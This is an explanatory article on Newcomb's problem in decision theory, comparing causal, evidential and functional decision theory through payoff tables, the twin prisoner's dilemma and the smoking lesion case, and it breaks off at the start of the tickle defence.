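# Newcomb-like problems: should a rational agent cooperate with a predictor that rewards or punishes it?

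## Newcomb's problem and the basic ideas

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A predictor with an excellent record has forecast what the agent will do and has already placed or withheld a large reward based on that forecast. The agent then chooses between two acts, one of which is a strong sign that the reward is there, while the other earns a little extra money whether or not it is. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which act is rational. The disagreement extends to other Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's act is correlated with something the agent cares about but does not cause it.

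William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at what he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner introduced it to a mass readership in his Scientific American column on mathematical games in July 1973, and received so many letters that he asked Nozick to go through them. Gardner printed Nozick's response the following year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

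### The two boxes

A being whose predictions the agent trusts almost completely has set out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). The being put the million in the second box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. In Nozick's version, the being also leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to decide by some random event. The agent knows these rules, and knows that the being has been right about nearly everyone so far and that the contents of the boxes were fixed before the agent began to choose. Later versions usually make the $1,000 box transparent and the other opaque, as David Schmidtz and Sarah Wright do in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

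| | The opaque box holds $1,000,000 | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Expected utility against dominance

Decision theorists express how much an agent values an outcome as a number, its utility. In Newcomb's problem they usually assume that utility is proportional to money, so dollars can stand in for it. When an act's result is uncertain, its expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. The standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

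The probabilities may depend on the act. A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a student wondering whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. These are conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one thing given that another is true. After a dull week of study, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. After a week of fun, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

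The same arithmetic gives the first argument about the boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure used in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019).

- Taking one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Taking both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by $979,000.

The second argument does not depend on probabilities. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. The million is either in the opaque box or it isn't, and the agent's choice will not change that. In each column of the table, two-boxing pays exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing. Two-boxing therefore dominates, so the agent should take both boxes.

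In 1969, most philosophers knew expected utility in Richard Jeffrey's form, which weights payoffs by probabilities conditional on the act. *Preface to this edition* (2016) recounts that Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and the principle of dominance. Both had seemed like common sense, but they lead to opposite choices in this problem.

Dominance reasoning can go wrong when acts affect states. If the student sorts the future into "I pass" and "I fail", not studying beats studying in both cases, because the week of fun is pleasant either way. But this ignores the effect of studying on whether she passes. Dominance therefore needs states that are independent of the acts, and whether it applies depends on which kind of independence is required. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing the act doesn't change the state's probability, and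 causally independent if the act has no influence on it. The student's states are neither. In Newcomb's problem, the states are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent, since taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there but does nothing to put it there.

Many of Gardner's readers insisted on probabilistic independence. If the states are instead "the being predicts correctly" and "the being predicts incorrectly", whose probabilities stay the same whatever the agent does, the dominance vanishes:

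| | The being predicts correctly | The being predicts incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Nozick had formulated the readers' rule in his own essay, then rejected it because of a case that involves no predictor. A person knows that one of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The person would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. But choosing the academic career would be evidence that he carries the gene, so if he decides by conditional probabilities, he should play baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because nobody can change who his father was by choosing a career. But he cautioned that whatever makes the gene case clearer than the boxes might also be a reason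 to decide the two cases differently, so anyone who draws the parallel also has to explain why one case is clearer.

### How accurate the predictor must be

The first argument does not depend on a nearly infallible being. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, the same for people who take one box and people who take both. One-boxing then has an expectation of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. The first exceeds the second when

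p > 0.5 + 1,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005.

A predictor barely better than a coin will do. At 51% the expectations are $510,000 and $491,000, and the gap widens quickly from there.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general rule that the two arguments conflict whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the predictor's reliability differs for one-boxers and two-boxers, the average of the two figures must exceed this threshold. Even if the large prize is worth only ten times as much as the small one, the threshold is 0.55. Because r is a ratio of values rather than dollar amounts, the threshold is also somewhat higher for an agent who values the second half-million dollars less than the first.

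Thirteen of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner with a solution rejected the conditions of the problem as impossible or inconsistent, some because they thought free choice incompatible with near-certain prediction. That objection loses most of its force because the threshold is only slightly better than chance, and nobody thinks that free will stops others from guessing our choices that well. People's intuitions may not match the expected payoffs at lower accuracies, however. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, even though the expected payoff is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two. The statistician Radford Neal thinks Nozick was wrong. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), he points out that philosophers routinely discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and that anyone who accepts the expectation argument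 at 95% has no obvious reason to reject it at 51%.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a twin

Newcomb's problem can also be stated without a predictor. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people choose separately whether to betray each other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if neither does. Lewis argued that this is two Newcomb problems side by side. To show the match, he changed the prizes so that each prisoner may take $1,000, which counts as betrayal, and a prisoner who declines it causes the other to receive $1,000,000. Each prisoner's payoffs are then the same as those in the first table above, with the column for a full opaque box relabelled "my partner declines".

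The last step is to show that a partner can stand in for a predictor. In Newcomb's problem the agent gets the million if and only if somebody predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000. Lewis noted that the prediction need not come before the choice. Making it earlier is one good way to ensure that the choice cannot influence it, but a simultaneous or later prediction would also work if the choice could not influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process produces a result that would justify one and the million depends on that result. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in the same predicament and seeing what it does. A poor replica is adequate because the threshold is so low. The most readily available replica of a person facing a choice is another person facing the same choice, such as the fellow prisoner.

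In the extreme version, two prisoners are so alike that each is practically certain they will choose the same way. Lewis credits this twin case to Nozick's original essay. With ordinary prison terms, silence can have the better expectation even if the prisoners are less alike. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both keep silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. A prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if she confesses and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if she stays silent. Silence has the better expectation whenever that confidence exceeds two thirds, although confessing still dominates, since it gives her a shorter sentence whatever her partner does.

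Lewis would take the $1,000 in both problems, however reliable the predictor and however similar the twin. His argument implies that the two problems have the same answer, but not which answer is right. A person who one-boxes because one-boxers tend to get their million should, by the same reasoning, cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. The argument also counters the objection that Newcomb's problem is science fiction, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

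Neal also sees a likeness, but a different one. He compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor studies a population and fills everyone's opaque box if most people in it would one-box, and nobody's if most would two-box. Suppose an agent knows that 80% of the population choose the same way, does not know which way, and regards herself as typical. Whichever act she picks, she should then be 80% confident that the majority picks it too. Her act is therefore evidence about the contents of her box, even though nobody has made a forecast about her in particular. Neal thinks that taking both boxes is clearly right here, and so is betrayal in the dilemma. Whether or not he is right about that, his impersonal case has the defining feature of a Newcomb-like problem, because the agent's act is correlated with something it does not cause.

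### What a well-posed case requires

Critics have doubted that the problem describes any possible situation, because the usual story doesn't explain how the being makes its predictions. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, has written that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. Neal replies by describing a version that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage.

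His participants are people drawn from a population that must include both one-boxers and two-boxers, as well as people who think carefully. Perfectly rational participants would all do the same thing, which would make prediction trivial. The predictor must examine the participant, make the prediction and fill the opaque box or leave it empty before she goes into a separate room, where she can deliberate for as long as she likes. If she could deliberate before the boxes were closed, she might influence the prediction, and the two arguments would no longer clearly conflict. She plays once, cares only about the money and has good evidence of the predictor's accuracy, and nobody involved can see the future.

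The most demanding condition is that the participant's own confidence in the prediction must match the predictor's general accuracy, whether she supposes that she will take one box or both, even after she has considered everything else she knows, including about herself. Neal illustrates how this condition can fail with a game-show story from the philosophical literature. A philosophy student faces a predictor with a 99% record who has asked her only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the box is empty before she chooses, and she learns nothing more from her choice.

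Deliberate randomising causes a similar breakdown. Suppose half the participants use a device that gives them an 80% chance of one-boxing, and the other half use one that gives them a 20% chance. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has chosen the 80% device can infer that her box is full, whatever the device selects. Neal still finds Nozick's penalty for randomisers arbitrary, and observes that people have little reason to randomise in the standard problem.

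Neal describes how a predictor could reach a useful accuracy by ordinary means. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, birthplace or brain volume, and learns how often each category one-boxes. In his two-category example, the larger category is 80% of the population and one-boxes 5% of the time, while the smaller one-boxes 55% of the time. A predictor who always forecasts the more common choice in a person's category correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. The predictor can equalize these figures at 77% by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for about 14% of the larger, chosen at random. The expected payoff is then $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

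Collecting the data would take some deceit. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do for real money, so the predictor would first have to use faked evidence of past success to convince a sample of people that the problem was real. Neal regards this as an ordinary practical difficulty, which seems fair. The participant's self-knowledge is the harder obstacle. If she knows her category and the rule for forecasting from it, she learns nothing about the prediction from her choice. The scheme works best when either her category or how its members tend to choose is unknown to her, and even then she may believe that some private quirk makes her an exception. That belief is harder to sustain when the predictor is very accurate, which is one reason to keep the 99% in the story even though the arithmetic doesn't need it. Neal admits that whether anyone could satisfy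 the condition in practice is an empirical question, and claims only that such a case is easy to imagine without magic.

Neal argues that predicting with close to 100% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology, and that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a human being in any case. If such a simulation were conscious, a participant could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and she might no longer face the standard problem. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to predict, because the predictor could first run an exact copy of it in the same artificial surroundings. Neal sets that case aside and thinks it is an open question whether the right choice for an AI would also be right for a human.

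Decision theorists have given three main answers to the problem. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the agent should judge an act by what it can expect the act to cause. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because the agent should judge an act by how good an outcome it can expect, given that it performs the act. Functional decision theory also recommends one box, but on the grounds that the agent should choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. It belongs to a family of "logical" decision theories, which, according to the Alignment Forum's entry on *Newcomb's Problem*, share the principle that an agent should decide as though it were choosing what its own algorithm outputs.

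## The case for taking both boxes: causal decision theory

Causal decision theory starts from the difference between evidence for an outcome and influence over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the second is more likely to land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Someone who has bet on heads for the second toss would be glad to see heads on the first, but if the first landed tails, they would gain nothing by secretly turning the coin over.

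Studying for an exam is evidence that a student will pass and also helps the student pass, whereas one-boxing is only evidence that the million is in the box. Causal theorists therefore keep the rule that an agent should maximise expected utility, but calculate it with different probabilities.

### How its founders defined the theory

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested the change in a letter to David Lewis in 1972. He replaced the probability of a state given an act with the probability of a conditional: if the agent were to do this, that state would obtain. Gibbard and Harper, in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978, reprinted 1981), developed the idea and made it public. They begin with the ordinary thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. The expected utility of an act A is then a sum over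 its possible outcomes O:

U(A) = Σ P(O would result if the agent did A) × value of O

Gibbard and Harper contrast U with a second quantity, V, which uses conditional probabilities. V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. They hold that a rational agent maximises U.

Their formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows how the formula fails without that assumption. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if you accepted. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false, so each gets probability zero, and the terrible bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it.

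Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), put forward a more general version. It relies on what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so she weights each one, K, by how likely she thinks it is:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

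Here V(A and K) is the value she expects if she does A and K is true. P(K) is an unconditional probability, so the weights are the same for every act. A hypothesis can also include chances, such as "if you took the bet, you would have a 50% chance of heads", so the coin bet gets its proper value of about −$99.50.

Brian Skyrms used the same formula but described the hypotheses differently, because he found ordinary "if I were to" conditionals too ambiguous to base the theory on. His hypotheses specify the factors that the agent can't influence but that causally affect the results of her acts. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) replaces conditional probabilities with an operation called imaging. In Joyce's view, to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done".

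A small example shows how imaging differs from conditioning. An agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is 99% accurate. She therefore divides her probability among four possibilities:

| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| She takes both boxes | 0.5% | 49.5% |

To condition on one-boxing, she discards the bottom row and scales up the top one, so the probability of a full box becomes 49.5/50, or 99%. To image on one-boxing, she moves the probability of each possibility in the bottom row to the most similar possibility in which she takes one box, which is the one where the box has the same contents. The probability of a full box is then 49.5% + 0.5% = 50%, the same as before she supposed anything about her act.

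Gallow proves that these versions agree under fairly mild assumptions, and argues that all the founders relied on counterfactuals, claims about what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. Lewis had similarly held that the versions he knew shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation.

### Why two-boxing always comes out $1,000 ahead

Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the opaque box would be full whatever the agent did, or it would be empty whatever she did. Let p now stand for her probability that the box is full.

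- Taking one box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000
- Taking both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of p. If p is 50%, the two figures are $500,000 and $501,000. An agent who knows that she follows causal decision theory, and that the predictor is 99% accurate, will put p at about 1%, which makes the figures $10,000 and $11,000. Her estimate of p may change as she notices which way she is leaning, but this never changes her decision. In problems where the predictor penalises every choice, however, the recommendation can shift each time the agent updates.

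The same calculation answers Gardner's readers, who avoided dominance by dividing the states into correct and incorrect predictions. The agent's choice causally affects whether the prediction is correct, but not the prediction itself. If the box is full, one-boxing would make the prediction correct and two-boxing would make it wrong. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000 + p × $1,001,000, which is again $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this kind of agreement important because a theory whose advice changed with the labelling of the states would support both answers at once.

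Another argument, which Nozick had already noticed, uses no formulas. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing, or full, since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows what the signal will be without seeing it, and her reason for acting on it would be just as good if the friend didn't exist. This seems to me the most persuasive argument for two-boxing, because it relies only on the ordinary practice of deferring to someone who shares your goals and knows more than you do.

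### Intervening on a causal graph

Statisticians and computer scientists now usually express causal claims with graphs, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) applies this method to Newcomb's problem. Each variable in the model has an equation that gives its causes, and the graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect.

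| Variable | Its causes in the model |
|---|---|
| The agent's decision theory | Traits the predictor can examine, such as age or education |
| The agent's beliefs about the problem | Those traits and the decision theory |
| The prediction | Those traits and the decision theory |
| The act | Those traits, the decision theory and the beliefs |
| The payoff | The act and the prediction |

Most of the variables have a separate random term for unexplained variation between people. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes first, or from the prediction to the act, because the agent doesn't know what was predicted.

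The graph allows two different questions about one-boxing. An observer who learns that someone took one box can reason backwards along the arrows, from the act to the traits and decision theory behind it, and then forwards to the prediction. That gives the ordinary conditional probability. An intervention sets the act from outside. To model it, one deletes the equation for the act and puts the chosen value in its place everywhere else. With the equation gone, the act carries no information about its usual causes, and the reasoning can only run forwards, to the payoff. Pearl writes this supposition as do(act), and in his notation the contrast is:

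- Evidential decision theory maximises E(payoff | act)
- Causal decision theory maximises E(payoff | do(act))

The act does not cause the prediction, so the probability of a full box is the same given do(one-boxing) as given do(two-boxing), and two-boxing again comes out $1,000 ahead. Evidential decision theory instead compares how often the predictor forecasts two-boxing for people who take both boxes and for people who take one. It recommends one box if the first rate exceeds the second by more than the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, this means its accuracy must exceed 50.05%.

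The graph shows the causal theorist's assumptions but doesn't justify them. Someone who thinks an agent should treat her own choice as an observation rather than an outside intervention can accept every arrow in it and still take one box.

### Managing the news

Lewis complained that the older theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The agent wants a million dollars, and one-boxing would be good news about whether she has it, but she has no control over whether she does. If she leaves the $1,000, she gives it up for an encouraging sign, much like a person who gives up a harmless pleasure only because people with a bad gene tend to enjoy it.

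Skyrms pointed out that an evidential agent would, oddly, pay a large sum to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box before she chooses. Once she has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. If the predictor is also 99% accurate about agents who look, it will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. She therefore expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't. A causal agent has no such reason to avoid looking, since she takes both boxes whatever she sees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

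As Gallow describes it in another paper, causal decision theory avoids managing the news by ignoring everything an act would indicate about the world. This goes further than the complaint about managing the news requires, because an agent could object to giving something up just to get good news and still think that some of the evidence her choice provides deserves weight.

### Before and after the prediction

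Causal decision theory recommends different choices at different times, because what the agent can influence changes. Before the predictor has studied her, she can still affect the forecast. Suppose she can sign a contract that forces her to take one box, and the predictor will be 99% accurate whether or not she signs. If she signs, she can expect $990,000. If she doesn't, she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract. Once the predictor has finished gathering information, she can no longer affect the forecast, so she would pay up to $1,000 to escape the contract.

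In *The Newcomb problem* (2004), Burgess defends this split. He argues that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, and that the high expected payoff of one-boxing relies on evidence the agent would have only if she took one box. She doesn't have that evidence while she deliberates, and on the evidence she does have, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. But if she is still in the first stage, before the predictor has collected its information, she should commit to one-boxing. Burgess sets the cutoff when the predictor collects the information, not when it fills the boxes. This is right on causal grounds, because a contract signed between those two points would come too late to affect the prediction.

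It is hard to commit without a contract. An agent who merely resolves to take one box knows that she will later have a reason to change her mind, and a good predictor knows it too. Burgess's later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which someone will pay you tonight for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you drink it. He holds that in both cases you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. This describes the agent's predicament accurately, but it doesn't show how a clear-headed person could form the intention.

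The Stanford Encyclopedia offers causal theorists a similar defence. It may be rational for an agent to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. If she comes to the choice without that disposition, she may have prepared badly, but two-boxing is still rational in the circumstances she now faces.

Sjölander asks which decision theory a policy-maker should instil in a population to give its members the highest average payoff. In his model, the answer depends on how much an agent's decision theory affects the prediction. If people's beliefs are accurate and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their acts, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act for everyone. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because a predictor who reads faces or brain activity may respond to the theory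 itself. Sjölander's comparison turns on Δ, the amount by which instilling causal rather than evidential decision theory raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. With the usual prizes, causal decision theory earns more only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, Δ is zero and causal decision theory earns $1,000 more. If the theory completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and causal decision theory earns $999,000 less.

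A causal theorist can accept all of this, since instilling a theory is an intervention that comes before the prediction. But it leads to an objection about self-endorsement. If a causal agent could rewrite her decision rule before meeting any predictor, she would replace it with one that takes one box. Critics find it suspicious that following a theory of rational choice would lead an agent to abandon it. In a comment on the essay *Can you control the past*, a reader imagines two convinced causal theorists who realise that they could precommit immediately, just by deciding to, and calls the resulting rule "Son-of-CDT". That rule would be strange, because the rewriting can influence only predictions based on information gathered afterwards. An agent who adopted it on Monday night would take one box from a predictor who examined her on Tuesday, but both boxes from one who had examined her earlier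 on Monday.

In *No Regrets*, Frank Arntzenius (2007) proposes that someone who chooses rationally should never be able to predict regret about her own choices. He argues that standard evidential decision theory violates this principle but standard causal decision theory does not. Newcomb's problem suggests why. A one-boxer can foresee that, once she learns what was in the box, she will wish she had taken the extra $1,000. A two-boxer who finds the box empty has no such regret about her choice, since one-boxing would have left her with nothing. She may regret not binding herself earlier, but that was a different decision. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes the charge against evidential decision theory in a post called *Desire Reflection*, and Arntzenius calls both standard theories unsatisfactory in the 2008 version of *No Regrets*.

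The self-endorsement objection therefore needs a stronger principle than the avoidance of foreseeable regret. It must require a theory to give the same advice about a later choice before and after the agent loses her influence over the prediction. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had earlier defended standard decision theory in other cases by arguing that disasters that happen only to agents who cannot bind themselves do not count against a decision rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and argues for rejecting it. Without that defence, a causal theorist can still answer a charge of inconsistency by saying that the two pieces of advice concern different acts with different effects, but the agent is still left wishing she had been built differently.

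### What the theory holds fixed

Causal theorists say that the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed when she compares the two acts. She can still use the predictor's record to form her beliefs, so she can be 99% sure that the box is empty as she reaches for both. They say she should use that same probability to evaluate taking only one. This is why her expectation for taking one box was $10,000 in the earlier calculation, although 99% of the people who take one box leave with a million.

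Critics think that figure shows that the theory leaves out the most important fact in the story. Leslie (1991) imagines an agent who has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing almost at random at the last moment, and has always found that the predictor foresaw the choice. After that many trials, the agent would find it hard to believe that one-boxing would probably yield nothing this time. The causal theorist replies that the record shows what happens to people who take one box, but not what would have happened to a two-boxer if she had left the $1,000. Nobody has ever observed the same agent choosing both ways from the same pair of boxes. Both sides accept the frequencies but disagree over whether such frequencies should guide a choice.

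The dispute also depends on what "if" means. Many people would say, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it." Gibbard and Harper count this conditional as false for someone who takes both boxes, even if the predictor never errs. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether English works this way. For example, someone who always sleeps eight hours and got up at eight this morning can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed earlier. The paper still allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the meaning they need, as Skyrms did openly and theorists who use interventions also do. But causal theorists who stipulate the meaning still have to argue that an agent should be guided by the resulting formula.

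The premise is harder to defend if the predictor is perfect. Some philosophers think that one-boxing is then plainly rational, because the only possible results are $1,000,000 and $1,000. But Howard Sobel argued that even a perfect predictor doesn't let the act influence the contents, so a one-boxer would still have done better by taking both. In *A resource-bounded agent addresses the Newcomb problem* (2010), John Pollock regards the usual arguments on both sides as incomplete and holds that considering how the predictor makes the forecast supports a form of causal decision theory.

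In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a case without a predictor. Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins her $10 if P is true and loses her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins her $1 if P is true and loses her $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Suzie can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if the past determines her acts, P is false if she takes Bet 1, so she loses $1, and true if she takes Bet 2, so she wins $1.

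Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, raises a related problem. Suppose an agent is confident that some deterministic theory of physics is true and cares only about speaking the truth. If someone asks whether the theory is true, she should surely say "yes". But on a deterministic theory, the past and the laws together determine her answer. To suppose that she answers "no" while the past stays the same, she must suppose that the laws are different, in which case "no" would be the true answer. Holding the past fixed, as the case for two-boxing does, thus threatens to remove her reason for giving the obviously correct answer. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends the theory by treating the laws as a kind of predictor and examining how the agent's view of her situation changes with her decision.

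## The case for taking one box: evidential decision theory

In Ahmed's case of the two bets, an agent who thinks that the past determines her choices can be sure that Bet 1 will lose her $1 and that Bet 2 will win her $1. Evidential decision theory recommends Bet 2, and it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. People who choose that way can expect a better outcome, and an agent who knows this should act on it even if her choice does not cause the outcome.

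### Jeffrey's formula

Richard Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision*. He treats an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take one box". An act can therefore have a probability, and a state of the world can have a probability given an act. The value of an act A is a sum over the possible states S:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × value of (A and S)

The vertical bar means "given". Lewis's causal formula differs only in the weights, which are the same for every act, while Jeffrey weights each state by the probability the agent would give it on learning that she had performed the act. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, states that Jeffrey's value for an act equals the causal expected utility the act would have if the agent were already sure of performing it. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 to an evidential agent facing a 99% accurate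 predictor, but only $10,000 to a causal agent who expects to take both boxes.

The student with the exam can also reach the right decision using conditional probabilities, without considering what studying causes. Jeffrey saw this as a virtue and long held that decision theory should do without explicitly causal notions (Joyce 2007, *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?*).

### Why a correlation could be a reason to act

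Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, summarizes the theory as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An act can be good news because it causes something good or because it is a symptom of something good, and the theory does not favor the first reason over the second.

One argument for evidential decision theory is that it is simpler, because it needs no information about causal relations. Weirich (2015) attributes this claim to Ahmed in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's 2014 book of the same name. Ahmed also doubts that there is any special causal relation for an agent to care about. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, quotes the book's opening remark that causality is "a pointless superstition". Schwarz shares Ahmed's distrust of metaphysics but thinks causal decision theory can do without it. A causal theorist can ask what would be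 the case if the agent chose A without settling how to analyse such suppositions. Schwarz grants that the evidential theory is conceptually simpler and counts this in its favour. The advantage is modest, though, because an agent may need exactly the causal information that Jeffrey left out.

Ahmed denies that choices come from some part of a person that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. He thinks outside influences affect a person's decision-making as much as they affect her digestion. If he is right, it is a mistake to model a choice as an intervention in Pearl's graphs, which cuts the act off from its usual causes. The same causes may shape both her choice and the forecast, so she would be ignoring evidence if she treated her choice as uninformative about the forecast.

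Ahmed, like many of Gardner's readers, accepts dominance reasoning only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, so neither side can refute the other just by citing dominance. He tries to break the deadlock with a case he calls Newcomb-Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

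| | One-boxing was forecast | Two-boxing was forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Both boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

With a reliable predictor, a causal agent will bet "right" at the second stage. Whether she took one box or both at the first stage, she would certainly have had $50 more by making the other choice there and betting "wrong". She therefore breaks the principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing, that an agent should never choose an option when she knows another would leave her better off. An evidential agent never accepted this principle, though she also breaks it by taking one box and betting "right".

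Weirich replies that the rule applies only to single choices, not to sequences, because an agent directly controls only her current choice. A causal theorist can consistently say this, but the argument for two-boxing then rests on a narrower principle than the general rule against knowingly doing worse.

### The smoking lesion

The standard counterexample to evidential decision theory resembles Nozick's case of the son who avoids an academic career. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with numbers, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

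Suppose she believes that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. Jeffrey's formula then gives:

- Refraining: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Smoking: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These are also the values of one-boxing and two-boxing with a 99% accurate predictor. The two problems have the same probabilities and payoffs under different labels:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
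|---|---|
| Taking both boxes | Smoking |
| Taking one box | Refraining |
| A disposition to take both boxes | The lesion |
| A forecast of two-boxing | Cancer |
| An empty opaque box | Death from cancer |
| A full opaque box | Survival |

Since Jeffrey's formula uses only probabilities and values, it treats the two cases alike. An evidential agent who takes one box must also give up smoking, although this does nothing for her health. Almost everyone thinks this is bad advice. A causal agent assigns the same probability to cancer whether she smokes or not, so she smokes and ends up $1,000 better off. Causal theorists conclude that one-boxing is irrational for the same reason that refraining from smoking is.

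### The tickle defence

Evidential theorists usually respond by asking how the lesion makes people smoke. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a post on a chapter of Ahmed's book, Schwarz goes through this "tickle defence", which Ahmed endorses. It runs as follows:

1. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke.
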